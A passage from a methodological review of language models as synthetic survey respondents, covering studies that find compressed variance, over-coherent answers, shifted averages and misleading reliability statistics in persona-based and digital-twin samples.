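The regression on human answers also estimates the mean answer for each profile. Real participants' answers correlate with this estimate at 0.44, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's, so synthetic answers follow the typical answer for a profile more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. The 0.44 is essentially the square root of the 19 percent of variance that the persona explains, so it is not independent evidence. Both models fall well short of the correlation of 1 that they would reach if they always gave the estimated mean.

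Gemini's answers correlate with those of the matched individuals at only 0.28, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. Nobody could predict these answers very well from the 31 attributes alone. The regression, trained on other participants' answers, reached 0.44. If a model's answers depend on the person only through the profile, their correlation with that person's answers should be roughly 0.44 times their correlation with the conditional mean. This gives 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the observed values. The models therefore match individuals poorly because the profile leaves most of a person's answer open and because they give its attributes the wrong weights.

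The wrong weights also affect how answers to different questions relate to each other. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{15}$ of the correlation matrix of the 15 questions, each of which gives the variance along one such pattern:

$$PR=\frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

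The ratio is 15 if no two questions correlate and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. These numbers are easier to grasp as correlations. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to 15, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries, so

$$PR=\frac{225}{15+210\,\overline{r^2}},$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different questions. Solving for the typical correlation gives about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A synthetic respondent who worries about the climate is thus more likely to hold the matching views on immigration and redistribution than a real one.

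Noise in the human answers explains some of this gap, because it weakens the correlations between questions as well as those with the persona. Suchecki and Florès corrected only the correlations with the persona. If 30 percent of the variance in every human answer were noise, the underlying correlations between questions would be about 0.28 and the participation ratio about 7. That ratio would still be well above the models' values, but less than twice as high.

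### Asking the same persona again

Repeating the prompt recovers only a small part of the variation missing from GPT-5-mini's answers. Suchecki and Florès put the 15 questions to the model three times for each of 1,000 personas, and about 70 percent of the pairs of answers were identical. The variance between runs averaged 0.098 in human units, which is 12 percent of the 0.808 that the profile leaves unexplained among real people. This share ranged from 4.5 percent for life satisfaction to 31.5 percent for loyalty to leaders. If the model drew its answers at random from the human distribution, the share would be about 100 percent on every question.

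This is equally consistent with a model that always gives its best guess and one that cannot randomize. Either way, a larger synthetic sample does not help much, because ten runs for each persona would mostly produce the same answer.

### Twins built from hundreds of answers

Answers still varied too little when Peng and colleagues gave the model more information about each person, using over 500 of that person's earlier answers to build a digital twin. Across 19 preregistered studies, for which the researchers fixed the analysis in advance, the average correlation between twin and person was only about 0.2.

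*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also reports accuracy scores from that project, where 1 is an exact match with the person's answer. Twins built from the full data, including hundreds of personal answers, scored 0.748, and twins built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. A model with no persona scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Answers that are close but not exact still earn a high score, and an answer near the middle of the human distribution is never very far from anyone's, so a model can score well without distinguishing between people.

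Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained very different results with twins built from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They gave three open-weight models between 38 and 766 facts and earlier answers for each of 500 participants, then tested the twins on 183 other questions. The average ratio of twin to human SD was 0.99 for Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Ministral 3. Answers from the best configuration correlated with the real participants' answers at 0.59, about three times the value in Peng and colleagues' studies.

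This is a counterexample to the claim that twins' answers are always too narrow, but only about seven of the 183 test questions dealt with attitudes, values or personality. The rest asked about such things as jobs, housing, income and migration, where one answer often helps predict another. For instance, someone who has reported their rent is unlikely to own the home they live in.

With demographic facts alone, the German twins' answers also had about three times the spread that their information justified. For the best possible guesser, the ratio of its SD to the human SD equals its correlation with the true answers, because both are $\sqrt{R^2}$. The twins' answers correlated with their humans' at between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the model and prompt, yet their average SD ratio was already 0.98. Most of their spread therefore did not match differences between the real respondents. An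 average ratio near 1 can also result from averaging questions on which the twins vary too much with questions on which they vary too little.

### Answers that are off on average

The models in the European study also got the average answers wrong, which caution alone would not explain. Gemini's average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.44 human SDs, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. Both models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. Compared with real Europeans, the personas were more interested in politics, more confident of their influence on it, more worried about the climate, more supportive of redistribution and less religious. The models erred in opposite directions on trust in other people. Gemini's personas were 0.56 SDs less trusting than the participants, while GPT-5-mini's were 0.49 SDs more trusting.

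*Machine Bias* (2025), by Julien Boelaert and colleagues, also reported errors in the average. According to Suchecki and Florès's summary, it found low variance and a strong bias within each topic, with the direction of the bias changing unpredictably from one topic to the next. This makes the bias hard to correct, because a researcher cannot use the bias measured on questions about religion to adjust answers about taxes. The errors in the European study were more regular, mostly toward civic engagement and liberal views, but on trust, a correction for one model can make another less accurate.

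Differences between models are even clearer in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026). Kim and Cho gave about 8,000 fictional Korean personas to each of two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google, and EXAONE, developed in Korea. The questions came from the Korea Media Panel Survey, a national survey of media use. Eight were about whether the person had used a service such as YouTube or generative AI, and others measured attitudes toward new technology on five-point scales. Because the personas don't correspond to real people, the study can compare groups and totals but not individuals.

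The estimated shares of users of the eight services were off by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. Gemini's errors varied with age in a way that suggests a stereotype of older people as offline, and its answers tended toward the low end. EXAONE's errors looked more like acquiescence. Kim and Cho measured how unevenly the errors fell across sex-and-age groups by subtracting the error for the most underestimated group from the error for the most overestimated one. This difference, which would be zero if a model had the same error for every group, averaged 50 points for Gemini and 35 for EXAONE.

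Yes-or-no questions have no middle answer, so the share of people answering yes determines the spread. In the survey, 62 percent of people used short-form video, which implies an SD of 0.48. Gemini's 25 percent gives 0.43, and EXAONE's 48 percent gives 0.50. EXAONE's answers have slightly more spread than the real population's, even though its share of users is 15 points too low. The gap on this item depended partly on how the question described short videos.

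Real data can remove much of the error in a synthetic panel, but the panel is then hardly needed. Kim and Cho used 30 percent of the real respondents to correct the bias and tested the result on the remaining 70 percent. The average error for sex-and-age groups fell from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. Using the answers of that 30 percent directly as the estimate gave an error of 3.6 points.

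### Statistical models with the same information

If compression comes from prediction itself, ordinary statistical models should show it too. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They had each method predict a respondent's answers to 14 questions. Three open-weight language models received the respondent's demographics and answers to 28 other questions, with no training on the survey. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, received the same information but first learned from about 960 other respondents. A logistic regression was trained the same way but received only the demographics.

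| Method | Exact answers | Ratio of predicted to human SD |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 46.6% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The statistical models' predictions are also narrow, even though these models have no rater preferences, no learned politeness and no difficulty with random numbers. With only demographics as input, which is what most persona prompts contain, the SD of the predictions fell to 38 percent of the SD of the human answers. The random forest's answers also varied less than those of two of the three language models. Ku and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes partly from the task itself.

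Differences between the questions support this. The party a person identifies with predicts well how much they like the Democratic Progressive Party, and on that question the SDs of the random forest and two of the language models were within 10 percent of the human SD, while Gemma3's was 83 percent of it. Opinions about a strong leader who ignores parliament follow party lines much less, and on that question the random forest's SD was 20 percent of the human SD and the language models' SDs were between 32 and 46 percent. All the predictions become narrower when the available information is less useful for predicting the answer, as the law of total variance implies.

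Still, two things limit what the comparison can prove. The prompts for the language models included the population's distribution of answers to each question, which may have widened the spread of the models' answers. The random forest's answers were narrow only because it was limited to one answer per person. Its trees also yield a probability for every option, and sampling from those probabilities would restore most of the spread.

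The language models' extra spread is not necessarily an advantage either. On a scale from independence to unification with China, the SD of gpt-oss's answers was 1.24 times the human SD, while the random forest's was 0.69 times. But the language models made many more mistakes about individuals, giving the exact answer in only 23 percent of cases on average, against 56 percent for the forest. Ku and colleagues suggest that wider answers may still be preferable where only the population's diversity matters, which is fair as long as the overall distribution is right.

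Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, compared Gemma3 12B with a random forest on ten political topics, using profiles of respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. The forest usually predicted individuals' answers as well as Gemma did, or slightly better. But when each method used the set of attributes that suited it best, Gemma's answers were closer than the forest's to the distribution of human answers on six of the ten topics.

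With only demographic attributes, however, the forest was much closer on several topics, including gun regulation, the economy and climate change. Both methods had the same facts about each person and had to choose one answer, so scarce information cannot explain the language model's larger error. The forest had learned from its training data how common each answer was. Gemma3 had to rely on its built-in assumptions about American opinion, which evidently influenced its answers more when the persona included few details.

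### How much of the compression is due to prediction

Prediction more than accounts for the average compression in the European study, because a perfect guesser's answers would have varied much less than either model's. The models' answers varied more mostly because the models exaggerated the differences between personas. Those differences would contribute 0.19 to the spread of a perfect guesser's answers, the same as for human respondents, but they contributed 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini.

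Prediction is enough to produce these answers, but it may not be their actual cause, because a model that cannot draw at random would give much the same answers.

Interest in politics is the only question where prediction clearly doesn't fully explain the narrow answers. A perfect guesser's answers would have 21 percent of the human variance, but GPT-5-mini's had only 13 percent. Even a guesser limited to whole scale points would divide the personas between "quite interested" and "hardly interested", which were almost equally common among the participants. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for nearly nine in ten personas. The most likely reason is that the model tends to give the socially approved answer, since good citizens are supposed to take an interest in politics.

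## Two questionnaires audited item by item

Besides average answers, people who develop questionnaires check whether respondents use every point of the rating scale, whether answers to items on the same scale rise and fall together, whether the subscales measure different things, and whether any single item draws odd answers. These checks belong to psychometrics, the science of measuring people with tests and questionnaires. A synthetic sample with the right averages can still fail them, which matters most to researchers who want to test a new questionnaire on synthetic respondents before recruiting people.

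Two pairs of researchers ran such checks in 2026. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the answers of 37 models with those of 263 Lithuanian employees on questionnaires about work. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong compared one model's answers with those of 6,245 Korean adults on a questionnaire about digital skills. They also worked out what a developer would have changed in the questionnaire based on the synthetic answers.

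### Work questionnaires in Lithuania

The 263 employees filled in an online survey in March and April 2020. It combined four questionnaires, each with three subscales, and had 18 items on attitudes toward change, 15 on engagement with change at work, 17 on work engagement and 18 on the employee's own performance. The work engagement items had seven answer options and the others had five.

Every model answered for the same 100 employees. The persona prompt held eleven facts, including gender, age, education, position and two ratings by the employee, from 1 to 10, of how intense recent changes at work had been and how relevant they were personally. The model returned all 68 answers in one reply. The averages over the 37 models were:

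| | Employees | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | 5% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | 38% |
| SD across one respondent's 68 answers | 1.19 | 0.79 |

All 37 models chose the endpoints less often and the midpoint more often than the employees did, even though the prompt told them to use the full scale. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever chose an endpoint. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning came closest to the employees' rate, choosing an endpoint for about 15 percent of its answers.

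The models did even worse on the differences between respondents. For the median model, the SD of an item across respondents was 0.55 times the human value on the performance items (30 percent of the human variance) and 0.47 times on the work engagement items (22 percent).

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of content, was a minor problem by comparison. The average shift was 0.24 human SDs. Twenty-nine models showed more acquiescence than the employees, and the rest showed less. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the largest shift, at 1.26, while Claude Sonnet 5 leaned toward disagreement, at −0.54.

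The models' average answer was 0.49 points lower than the employees'. Some of the gap arises because the models avoided the top of the scale. If all the missing endpoint answers had come from the top and moved down one step, the mean would have fallen by 0.22. The rest must come from longer moves, such as from 5 to 3, or from lower answers elsewhere on the scale.

### Thirty employees and one statement

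Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined the statement "I don't like changes" in a smaller experiment, in which 31 models answered it 20 times for each of 30 employees. Eight of these employees had themselves answered 1, thirteen 2, eight 3 and one 4, giving a mean of 2.07 and an SD of 0.83.

GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts. Its mean, 1.99, was close to the employees', but its answers showed almost none of the differences between people.

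Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem. It used all five answers, and its average answers for different personas varied more (SD 0.95) than the employees' own answers did. But its averages had a correlation of −0.94 with the employees' ratings of how relevant the changes were. Among all 263 employees, the correlation between these ratings and their own answers was only −0.14. One 48-year-old woman in manufacturing rated the relevance at 2 out of 10 and answered 3 to the statement. Gemini 3 Flash answered 5 for her twelve times and 4 eight times. A 29-year-old woman in services rated the relevance at 9 and gave the group's only 4. The model answered 2 for her nineteen times and 1 once.

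The models therefore treated a weak clue as a strong one, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini had done with "following rules" in the European survey. Across the 31 models, the average correlation between a persona's answers and the answer of the employee it was based on was 0.05, and no model exceeded 0.26. Repeating the prompt added little variety. The SD over 20 answers for the same persona averaged 0.21, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.03.

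The individual correlations are imprecise because they come from one item and 30 people. But the pattern is very consistent across models, since 29 of the 31 had a correlation with the relevance rating below −0.30.

### Subscales that merge

A questionnaire with subscales is meant to measure related things separately. For instance, someone who works with great energy but doesn't find the work meaningful should score high on vigour and lower on dedication if the questionnaire is good.

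Researchers often use the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) to check whether two subscales measure different things. It divides the typical correlation between items from different subscales by the typical correlation between items from the same subscale. If items correlate at 0.60 within their subscales and 0.30 across them, the ratio is 0.5 and the subscales are clearly distinct. If the correlation across subscales is 0.55, the ratio is 0.92, which is above the usual limit of 0.85, and the subscales measure almost the same thing.

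The four work questionnaires contain 12 pairs of subscales. In the employees' answers, 4 pairs (33 percent) exceeded the limit, so the questionnaires do not separate their subscales perfectly even in people. In the models' answers, an average of 67 percent of pairs exceeded it. Mistral Large 3 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast exceeded it on 11 of the 12 pairs, and only Qwen3.5 397B matched the human rate. These percentages exclude pairs whose ratio is undefined, for example because every persona gave the same answer to an item.

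A synthetic employee with a favourable attitude tends to be favourable about everything, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call over-coherence. On the performance questionnaire, a single general factor explained 45 percent of the items' shared variance in the human data and an average of 58 percent in the synthetic data. The European survey showed the same tendency across political topics.

Over-coherence also raises Cronbach's alpha. When models were compared with the employees on each subscale, the model's alpha was higher in 79 percent of comparisons. The median excess was 0.05. Alpha rises when the variation specific to single items shrinks more than the variation the items share. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the higher values to the narrow range of the answers, but a uniform narrowing would leave alpha unchanged.

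They suggest two ways this might happen. A model may read the persona as a type, such as a conscientious worker, and answer every item to suit that type. It may also settle on a number early in its reply and reuse it for similar statements. The Korean results suggest that this second mechanism is not the full explanation, since Song and Hong sent each item in a separate request and still obtained an alpha close to the human one.

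### Factor structure

Factor analysis is another way to check the structure of a questionnaire. It looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations, and gives each item a loading on each dimension, which expresses how strongly the two are related. To compare a model with people, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė matched up the factors from both analyses and calculated Tucker's congruence coefficient,

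$$\varphi=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the loadings of item $i$ in the two analyses. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings have the same proportions. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.85 indicate a fair match.

The rule is too lenient here. In a second calculation, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels in the model's analysis 500 times and recomputed the coefficient each time to see how high it gets when the items no longer match.

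| Questionnaire | Average congruence | With shuffled items | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes toward change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest congruence, but most of it would remain if the items were in random order, probably because one general attitude runs through all 17 items and gives them similar loadings. The performance questionnaire is a harder test because it mixes statements about good work with statements about counterproductive behaviour. All 30 models with a usable factor solution were clearly above chance on it, so their answers do group related statements about work together. The models are much less successful at reproducing finer distinctions within the same attitude.

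### A statistical model without personas

To judge whether a language model adds anything, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also generated respondents with simple statistical methods. The strongest comparison is a Gaussian copula. It estimates from real answers how common each option is for each item and how strongly each pair of items is related. For each new respondent, it then draws correlated random numbers, one per item, and converts each to the scale point at the corresponding position in the human distribution for that item. The copula does not have access to the item wording or any persona.

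They scored similarity to the employees from 0 to 1. Answer distributions and item correlations each count for 25 percent of the score, reliability counts for 20 percent, and a mediation effect and differences between demographic groups together make up the remaining 30 percent. For the table, they fitted the copula only to data from the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate.

| Source of the answers | Total score | Answer distributions | Item correlations | Reliability |
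|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 real employees | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| MiniMax M3, the best language model | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Random draws for each item separately | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The best language model only matches the copula overall, and it is far behind on answer distributions, where no language model did better than 0.90. Reliability differs little among the language models or between them and people.

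One objection is that the copula learns from real answers to the same questionnaire, while the language models receive only a profile. A researcher with no human data can't use the copula. But the profile seems to add little information. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave a copula the same profile facts as the language models, its score on people it had not learned from was 0.93, about the same as without them.

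Averaging the answers of all 37 models did not help either. The resulting sample scored 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed even more of the variation between respondents.

The August 2026 version of the audit gave a different ranking. In *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up mainly about models that return a probability for each answer, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) explain the scoring errors they corrected in October. They had reversed the employees' answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. A synthetic employee who rejected the statement "I usually resist new ideas" therefore counted as someone who resists them. They had also left the match of answer distributions out of the copula's total. GPT-5.4 mini originally led with 0.714, ahead of the copula with 0.688. With the corrected scoring, GPT-5.4 mini is tenth among the original models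 and behind the copula.

The acquiescence shift also changed, from 0.84 human SDs in the August version to 0.24 after correction. The August version used an index that rose when answers followed the content of the items. The findings on endpoints and midpoints did not change, because reversing answers swaps 1 and 5 and leaves 3 unchanged.

With so few respondents, the total score evidently cannot rank a good synthetic sample against a real one, largely because its mediation and demographic parts are so noisy. In the follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everyone against the 100 simulated employees alone and added a second sample of 100 real employees, who averaged 0.79, below the best language model's 0.84. The answer distributions still show a clear difference. The second human sample scored 0.99 on them, while the best language model again reached at most 0.90. Eleven newer models,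 including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not improve on the older ones in total score.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė got clearer evidence by testing whole respondents. They trained two classifiers to tell real respondents from synthetic ones by their answers. Given one of each, the classifiers identified the synthetic respondent about 99 percent of the time for the median language model and 97 percent of the time for the most convincing one. They did no better than guessing when the copula generated the synthetic respondents.

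### Digital skills in Korea

The Korean data come from a 2025 national survey on the digital divide. It asked people whether they could do 14 tasks without help, seven on a computer and seven on a smartphone or tablet, such as sending files, installing software and removing malware. The four answers were "not at all", "not really", "somewhat" and "very much", with no neutral option.

Song and Hong took 1,300 fictional personas from a collection published by Nvidia, chosen to match the Korean adult population in age, education, region and sex. Each persona also had short descriptions of work, family and cultural life. The model was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which produced a brief reasoning text before each answer. As in Kim and Cho's study, the personas do not correspond to individual participants.

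| | Computer: people | Computer: personas | Mobile: people | Mobile: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "not at all" among all answers | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| "Not at all" on all seven items | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| "Very much" on all seven items | 10.7% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |

The model answered "not at all" only 16 times in 9,100 answers about computers. People who cannot use a computer are missing from the synthetic sample. The difference between survey participants and personas is greatest for people over 60 with no more than primary education. In this group, 86 percent of the participants answered "not at all" to every computer item, but none of the personas did. On a total score from 7 to 28, these participants averaged 7.5 and the corresponding personas averaged 14.6.

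Song and Hong found that only one of the 59 personas in this group expressed low ability, so for the others the model had to infer ability from age and education. The prompt also told the model not to guess from stereotypes, but removing this instruction in a preregistered test made almost no difference to the result.

### People and items on one scale

To measure how much more skilled the personas appeared than real Koreans, Song and Hong used the Rasch model, which places people and items on the same line. A person's position is their skill, $\theta$, and an item's position is its difficulty, $\delta$. The further someone is above an item, the higher the answer they are likely to give.

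With four possible answers, three thresholds mark the points where the likelier answer changes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. If $P_s$ is the probability of answer $s$ and $\tau_s$ is the threshold between $s$ and $s+1$, then

$$\ln\frac{P_{s+1}}{P_s}=\theta-\delta-\tau_s.$$

This scale is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. Each extra logit of skill multiplies the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers, rather than the lower, by about 2.7.

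Song and Hong estimated the difficulties and thresholds from the human answers and then held them fixed while they located the personas. On the computer scale, where the average item is at 0, people had a mean of 0.31 and personas a mean of 2.72. The thresholds were −3.59, 0.04 and 3.55. For an item of average difficulty, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Someone at the human mean (0.31) | Someone at the persona mean (2.72) |
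|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 0% |
| Not really | 42% | 5% |
| Somewhat | 55% | 66% |
| Very much | 2% | 29% |

Korean adults are therefore about equally likely to be on either side of the scale, while the typical persona is confident with computers. The gap was smaller on the mobile items, where the mean was 1.21 for people and 2.07 for personas.

The personas also varied less in skill than the people did. The standard deviation was 0.62 times the human value for computers and 0.73 times for mobile devices. Most of this narrowing was in the tails, especially for mobile devices, where the middle half of the personas covered nearly the same range as the middle half of the people.

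A high average and a narrow spread both make low answers rarer, and a simulation shows how much each contributes. Song and Hong simulated respondents who answer exactly as the Rasch model predicts. With the mean and SD of real people, these respondents answered "not at all" to 21 percent of the computer items. Raising their mean to that of the personas lowered the share to 7.7 percent, and also narrowing their spread to match lowered it to 1.8 percent. The language model gave that answer to 0.2 percent of the items, about a tenth as often as simulated respondents with the same mean and spread. On the mobile items, the matched simulation produced 3.9 percent and the language model 0.3 percent.

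The simulation assumes that skill is normally distributed, which is not quite right, because Korea has a large group of people with no computer skills. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that the model avoided the bottom category, as well as rating the personas too highly and too uniformly.

### Answers that fit too well

The Rasch model also predicts how much a person's answers should scatter. For example, someone of average skill will sometimes give a surprisingly low answer to an easy item. The infit statistic compares the actual scatter with the predicted amount. Its expected value is 1, with higher values indicating erratic answers and lower values indicating answers that are too predictable.

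On the human scale, infit for the participants ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. For the personas, it was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 items. Song and Hong also repeated all the questions three times for 200 personas. The variance between repetitions was about a third of what the Rasch model implies for a person of fixed skill. The language model ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, but its reasoning before each answer may have narrowed the choice.

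The two malware items were the exceptions, with infit of 1.46 and 1.78. Relative to the other tasks, the model rated removing malware as much harder than people did. When Song and Hong estimated item difficulties from the synthetic answers alone, these two items were 5.6 and 8.7 logits above the average item, far outside the range of difficulty in the human data. A model can thus exaggerate differences between tasks, just as it exaggerates differences between people.

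### Why alpha stays near 0.94

A researcher would not detect any of this from the alphas. For the computer items, alpha was 0.965 for people and 0.944 for personas, and both values would count as excellent.

This is because alpha depends only on the ratio between the sum of the item variances and the variance of the total score, and both had shrunk by similar proportions. In the synthetic data, the sum of the item variances was 0.45 times the human value and the variance of the total score was 0.41 times the human value. Setting the human total-score variance to 100 makes the calculation easy to follow:

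| Computer items | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the total score | 100 | 41 |
| Sum of the seven item variances | 17.3 | 7.8 |
| Difference, as a share of the total-score variance | 0.827 | 0.810 |
| Alpha, which is 7/6 times that share | 0.965 | 0.945 |

The variance is down by more than half, and alpha is down by 0.02. (The result differs from the published 0.944 only because of rounding.) On the mobile items, both variances were 0.51 times the human values, so the factor cancels and alpha doesn't change.

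Among real people, a narrower sample would normally have a lower alpha, because people with similar skills differ less from one another while each person's answers remain as erratic as before. In Song and Hong's simulation, giving respondents the personas' mean and spread instead of the human ones lowered alpha by about 0.055. The alpha of the actual synthetic answers was lower than the human alpha by less than half that amount on the computer items and by almost nothing on the mobile items. The synthetic answers had less random scatter as well as smaller real differences, and the two reductions nearly cancelled out in the formula.

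### What a developer would have changed

A developer who used the synthetic answers as a pilot study would first notice that no persona chose the bottom category, "not at all", on three of the computer items and two of the mobile items. With all four categories, a Rasch analysis of the synthetic computer answers fails to reach a stable solution, and one of the mobile answers puts the lowest threshold at an absurd −14.7 logits. The standard remedy is to merge a rarely used category with its neighbour. Merging "not at all" with "not really" makes both analyses work, so the developer would have no reason to doubt the decision.

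Song and Hong then merged the same categories in the human data. The share of people with the lowest possible score on the computer items rose from 14 to 26 percent, since people who can do nothing now had the same score as people who can do a little. Measurement error grew from 8 to 16 percent of the variance in estimated skill. On the mobile items, the share with the lowest score rose less, from 6 to 9 percent. The merger would have removed a category that works well for people in order to fix a problem that only the language model had.

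The developer would also have misjudged how difficult the questionnaire should be. The real adults' average is close to that of the computer items, but a seventh of the adults are at the very bottom, so the questionnaire needs some easier items, or perhaps an opening question that identifies people who don't use computers. The personas' average is 2.7 logits above the average item, which makes the items look far too easy and suggests writing harder ones. For mobile devices, adding harder items would be sensible based on either the real or the synthetic answers, but the synthetic answers give no sign of the people at the bottom.

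Synthetic answers did better at finding faulty items. Neither source had an item above Song and Hong's main limit for erratic answers. At a stricter limit, the two malware items were flagged in both sources, and the results differed on only one other item. This agreement is partly accidental, because the synthetic analysis had placed the malware items far from the rest.

These conclusions come from one questionnaire and one model, gpt-oss-120b, which is no longer among the strongest. But the Lithuanian audit also included this model, and its use of the endpoints there was typical of the 37 models. A developer who chose another model would probably find similar gaps, though not necessarily at the bottom of the scale.

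### Too low in Lithuania, too high in Korea

A default to mid-to-high answers, such as 3 on a four-point scale or 4 on a five-point scale, could explain the Korean results but not the Lithuanian ones. On the Lithuanian questionnaire, the models' average was about half a point too low, although agreement is the favourable answer to most of the items. A general pull toward socially approved answers should have raised the average, but the prompt told the models not to adjust their answers for social approval, which may have had some effect.

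A model that favours moderate answers makes the average too low when most people answer above the middle of the scale, and too high when most answer below it. This could explain much of the Lithuanian shift, but it doesn't explain the Korean shift on computer skills, because real Koreans already averaged close to the centre of that scale. The model must also have overestimated how well Koreans use computers.

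The model avoided the bottom of the scale more than the top. Personas almost never chose the lowest category on either the computer or the mobile items. They answered "very much" to all seven computer items as often as people did. They did so on the mobile items less than half as often as people, even though their average skill was higher, so the model probably avoided the top category somewhat there.

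gpt-oss-120b answered as if older Koreans with little schooling had skills that most of them lack. Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to make the opposite mistake in Kim and Cho's study, treating older Koreans as offline.

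## Personality, value and health questionnaires

On many personality, value and health questionnaires, one end of the scale looks better than the other. Most people would rather appear considerate than cold, and would rather say they sleep well than say they worry constantly. Survey researchers call this tendency to give answers that make a good impression social desirability bias. Language models show a similar bias, which shifts average answers toward the better-looking end of the scale rather than toward the middle.

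If people average 4.0 on a five-point item about being considerate, a model that favours the middle will average less, and one that favours approved answers will average more. If people average 0.4 on a symptom item scored from 0 (never) to 3 (nearly every day), a model that favours the middle (1.5) will report too many symptoms, and one that favours approved answers will report too few. The two tendencies shift answers in opposite directions on both items because most people answer on the approved side of the middle. They shift answers in the same direction only when people's average is on the unflattering side of the middle, as it might be for an item about exercising enough.

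### Big Five questionnaires

Most personality research uses the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset easily). In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and eight other scales, on topics such as aggression and mood. They used 150 generic personas, each made up of four or five random sentences about a fictional person, and 1,000 demographic personas, which listed the age, sex, occupation, income and similar facts of real participants in a British survey. The survey also supplied 123,828 complete human records for comparison.

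With demographic personas, both models' answers clustered on 2 or 4, whichever was more flattering. The personas were agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and calm, but seldom extremely so. The answers therefore show both pulls, towards the flattering side of the scale and away from its end. With generic personas, GPT-3.5 mostly answered 3, while GPT-4's answers were distributed much like people's.

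The demographic personas also gave incoherent answers. Cronbach's alpha reached the usual minimum of 0.70 on only three of the 13 scales for GPT-3.5 and four for GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 with generic personas reached it on all 13. In the Lithuanian work questionnaires, by contrast, synthetic answers were too coherent. Alpha was probably low for the demographic personas because age, income and occupation indicate very little about personality. If a model gives nearly everyone the same answer to each item, the few remaining differences have little to do with a common trait, and alpha falls. The generic personas contained more clues about behavior.

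On average, a persona's trait score differed from that of the matching participant by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The errors were larger for people who were disagreeable, careless, introverted or anxious. Petrov and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training for friendly behaviour is partly responsible. Any model that gives everybody roughly the same pleasant profile should show this pattern, since these people are furthest from that profile.

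Later studies found much the same. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared 111 Italian students with two samples of 150 answer sets from GPT-4 Turbo, on a questionnaire with two items for each Big Five trait. For the first sample, the prompt only told the model to answer as an Italian university student. For the second, it added a random age, gender, field of study, housing situation and working status. The students' answers to an item typically had an SD above 1.2. The model's answers in the first sample varied far less, and hardly at all on several items. Adding the personal details restored only part of the missing variation.

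Both synthetic samples scored higher than the students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, as expected if the model's answers were biased toward socially desirable traits. However, they scored lower on conscientiousness, which is also socially desirable. The model may have been following a stereotype of students.

The personas did not make the relations between traits more realistic. Carpi and De Vincenzo correlated the trait correlations in the human data with those in the synthetic data and got 0.37 without personas and 0.08 with them. Five traits form only ten pairs, so neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the difference between them means little. Still, some correlations in the persona sample had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism, so the variation that personas added differed from human variation in pattern as well as size.

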